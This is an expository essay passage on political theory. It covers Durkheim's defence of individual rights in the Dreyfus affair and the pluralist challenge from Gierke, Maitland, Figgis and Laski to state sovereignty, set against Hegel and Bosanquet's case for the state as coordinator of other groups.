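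Durkheim adds that an individualist can consistently believe that society produces individuals, since even the belief that each individual is sacred comes from society. Lukes points out that this undermines the supposed link between liberalism and methodological individualism, which Durkheim firmly opposed. Lukes also thinks the essay refutes those who saw Durkheim as a forerunner of totalitarian nationalism. Bowring describes a recent revival of interest in Durkheim's "moral individualism" among scholars who want to combine liberal and communitarian ideas.

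The argument from cohesion depends on facts that could have been different. French people in 1898 also shared a language, schools and a fear of Germany, so the second step is overstated. The campaign for Dreyfus divided the country bitterly, and Brunetière could say that silence would have kept it more united. The argument also does not protect a prisoner whose wrongful conviction is never discovered, because a sacrilege nobody knows about does not weaken anyone's faith.

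Durkheim also makes a better argument, that no reason of state can excuse an outrage against a person when that person's rights stand above the state. Even if the army's authority and the rights of the accused did conflict, he says, a public institution is only a means, and giving up the end to save the means would be to lose, for the sake of living, what makes life worth living. This argument would hold even if injustice made France more united, and it would also apply to the forgotten prisoner. But the essay offers little to convince readers who do not already accept it, because Durkheim explains why modern people regard the person as sacred more than he shows that they are right.

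Durkheim also rejects Brunetière's demand that civilians defer to the generals. He is willing to defer to experts, as a chemist relies on physicists' results without checking them, but he thinks people need no special knowledge to judge whether a court may condemn a man without hearing his defence.

### Churches, unions and towns as persons

So far "the whole" has mostly meant the nation or the state. A group of legal historians, later known as pluralists, questioned this assumption. Otto von Gierke (1841–1921) studied the guilds, towns and fellowships of medieval Germany and concluded that such groups are real persons with wills of their own. F. W. Maitland (1850–1906) brought Gierke's work to English readers. In Maitland's account of this view, a fellowship is "a living organism and a real person", not a fiction that the state invents for its convenience.

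The dispute had practical consequences. In 1900 most of the Free Church of Scotland joined another Presbyterian church, and a small minority refused. In 1904 the House of Lords awarded the minority all the Free Church's property, because the majority had departed from the principles the donors had given it to support. Parliament had to pass an Act the next year to divide the property between the two sides. J. N. Figgis, an Anglican priest and historian, thought the judges had treated a church as a fixed set of instructions rather than as a living society that could change its principles.

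Figgis's *Churches in the Modern State* (1913) accepts that personality develops only in society but denies that this supports the modern state. When Aristotle put the city before the individual, he meant a community small enough to gather in one place, which could plausibly shape the whole of a person's life. Modern people owe their tastes and morals at least as much to a family, a village, a school or a church as to the state. Figgis sees society as a hierarchy of groups, many of which act as though they were single persons, rather than as a "sand-heap of individuals" facing the state.

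Overlapping memberships are a serious difficulty for organicists. A hand belongs to one body, but a railwayman in 1913 could belong to a Methodist chapel, a trade union, the city of Leeds and the United Kingdom at once. If membership made him an organ, he would be an organ of four bodies, which could make different demands on him. An organicist who replies that only the state is a real body has to explain what the state has that the chapel lacks, since the chapel may have shaped him more.

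Figgis blames the lawyers for the belief that the state is the only real body. He thinks the idea of undivided power suited a small Greek city and was then passed to the Roman emperors, to popes and kings, and finally to parliaments. He also thinks it never matched the facts. In law, the British Parliament was sovereign over every part of the Empire. Yet when South African authorities used immigration law to treat fellow subjects unjustly, Parliament did not dare to overrule them.

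Harold Laski, an English political theorist then teaching at Harvard, drew a more radical conclusion. In *Studies in the Problem of Sovereignty*, Laski (1917) points out that a Quaker may receive one order from the state in wartime and another from his religious society. Saying that the state's order overrides the other only reports the state's own view. Laski argues that the state's will comes first only as far as people accept it, and that Parliament could not in fact abolish Roman Catholicism in England by passing a law. In *The Foundations of Sovereignty and Other Essays*, Laski (1921) notes that people were coming to call this the theory of the "pluralistic state".

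Laski is right that legal supremacy does not guarantee obedience. But he sometimes writes as if the group that commands the most loyalty also deserves the most. A gang may command more loyalty in its streets than the police, but we do not conclude that its orders have a better claim to obedience. Elsewhere he says that a law has to be justified by its consequences, which is a much better test because it applies to gangs, churches and parliaments alike.

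### Why the state should rank above other groups

*Pluralism and the Personality of the State* sums up pluralism as the belief that the state is one group among many and so cannot be sovereign. Hegel and Bosanquet thought the state differs from other groups because it alone adjusts them to one another. Hegel warned that Corporations without the state's supervision would harden into closed guilds. Bosanquet thought the same of families and churches, and asked readers to picture a person who lived solely for one of them. He called the state the "operative criticism of all institutions", meaning that it keeps each of them open to the needs of the rest.

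Sweet brings out the more practical side of Bosanquet's case. If several authorities had an equal right to enforce their orders, they could impose incompatible duties on the same person, leaving it unclear what he had to do. If the railwayman's chapel forbade Sunday work, his union had agreed to Sunday shifts, and both could fine him, he would lose money whatever he did.

Figgis concedes that the groups in a society need a strong power above them to prevent injustice, but he denies that this power creates them. That seems the right conclusion to draw from the need for coordination. A referee has the last word on the rules of a match, and the teams might fight without him, but it does not follow that they exist for his sake or that he may tell them how to train. Similarly, the need for a final authority gives the state a special task and as much power as that task requires, but it does not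 show that the state's good ranks above that of a church or a union, still less above that of their members.

It is also doubtful that the state does most of the criticising. Hobhouse objects that criticism needs free discussion, which is the opposite of force, and that most of it comes from voluntary bodies. The state usually acts late, when a decision needs enforcing. Quakers and others had campaigned against the slave trade for decades before Parliament abolished it in 1807. Hobhouse compares the state to a skeleton, which a body needs but which hardly makes life worth having. Sweet uses the same comparison on Bosanquet's behalf to show that society depends on the state. They can both be right, because the state can be indispensable to society without being its purpose.

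If coordination is what counts, some matters need a larger body than the nation. Countries that share a river have to agree about dams and pollution, and by Bosanquet's reasoning this would call for an authority above them. He half admits this when he says that a person looking for a satisfying life will be driven on "at least as far as the State, and perhaps further". His reason for stopping at the nation was common experience, but a mining village may have more of that than the nation does.

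A better reason for putting the state above other groups in some matters is that it can protect individuals from those groups. According to the encyclopedia article *Figgis, John Neville*, Figgis held that a group's authority comes from its members' consent. But parents bring children into a church before they can consent to anything, and a worker may have to join a union to keep his job. Walter Osborne, a railway worker, objected when his union used its funds to support the Labour Party, and in 1909 the House of Lords ruled in his favour. Four years later Parliament let unions raise money for politics again, provided that members could refuse to contribute, a right they could hardly have won on their own.

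Individuals need protection from the state for the same reason, and other groups can help to provide it. When Britain introduced conscription in 1916, the law allowed exemptions on grounds of conscience, which Quakers had pressed for. Local tribunals often refused them or granted them only in part, and several thousand objectors went to prison. Parliament kept the final authority throughout, but it recognised, however grudgingly, that some citizens put another duty before their duty to the state.
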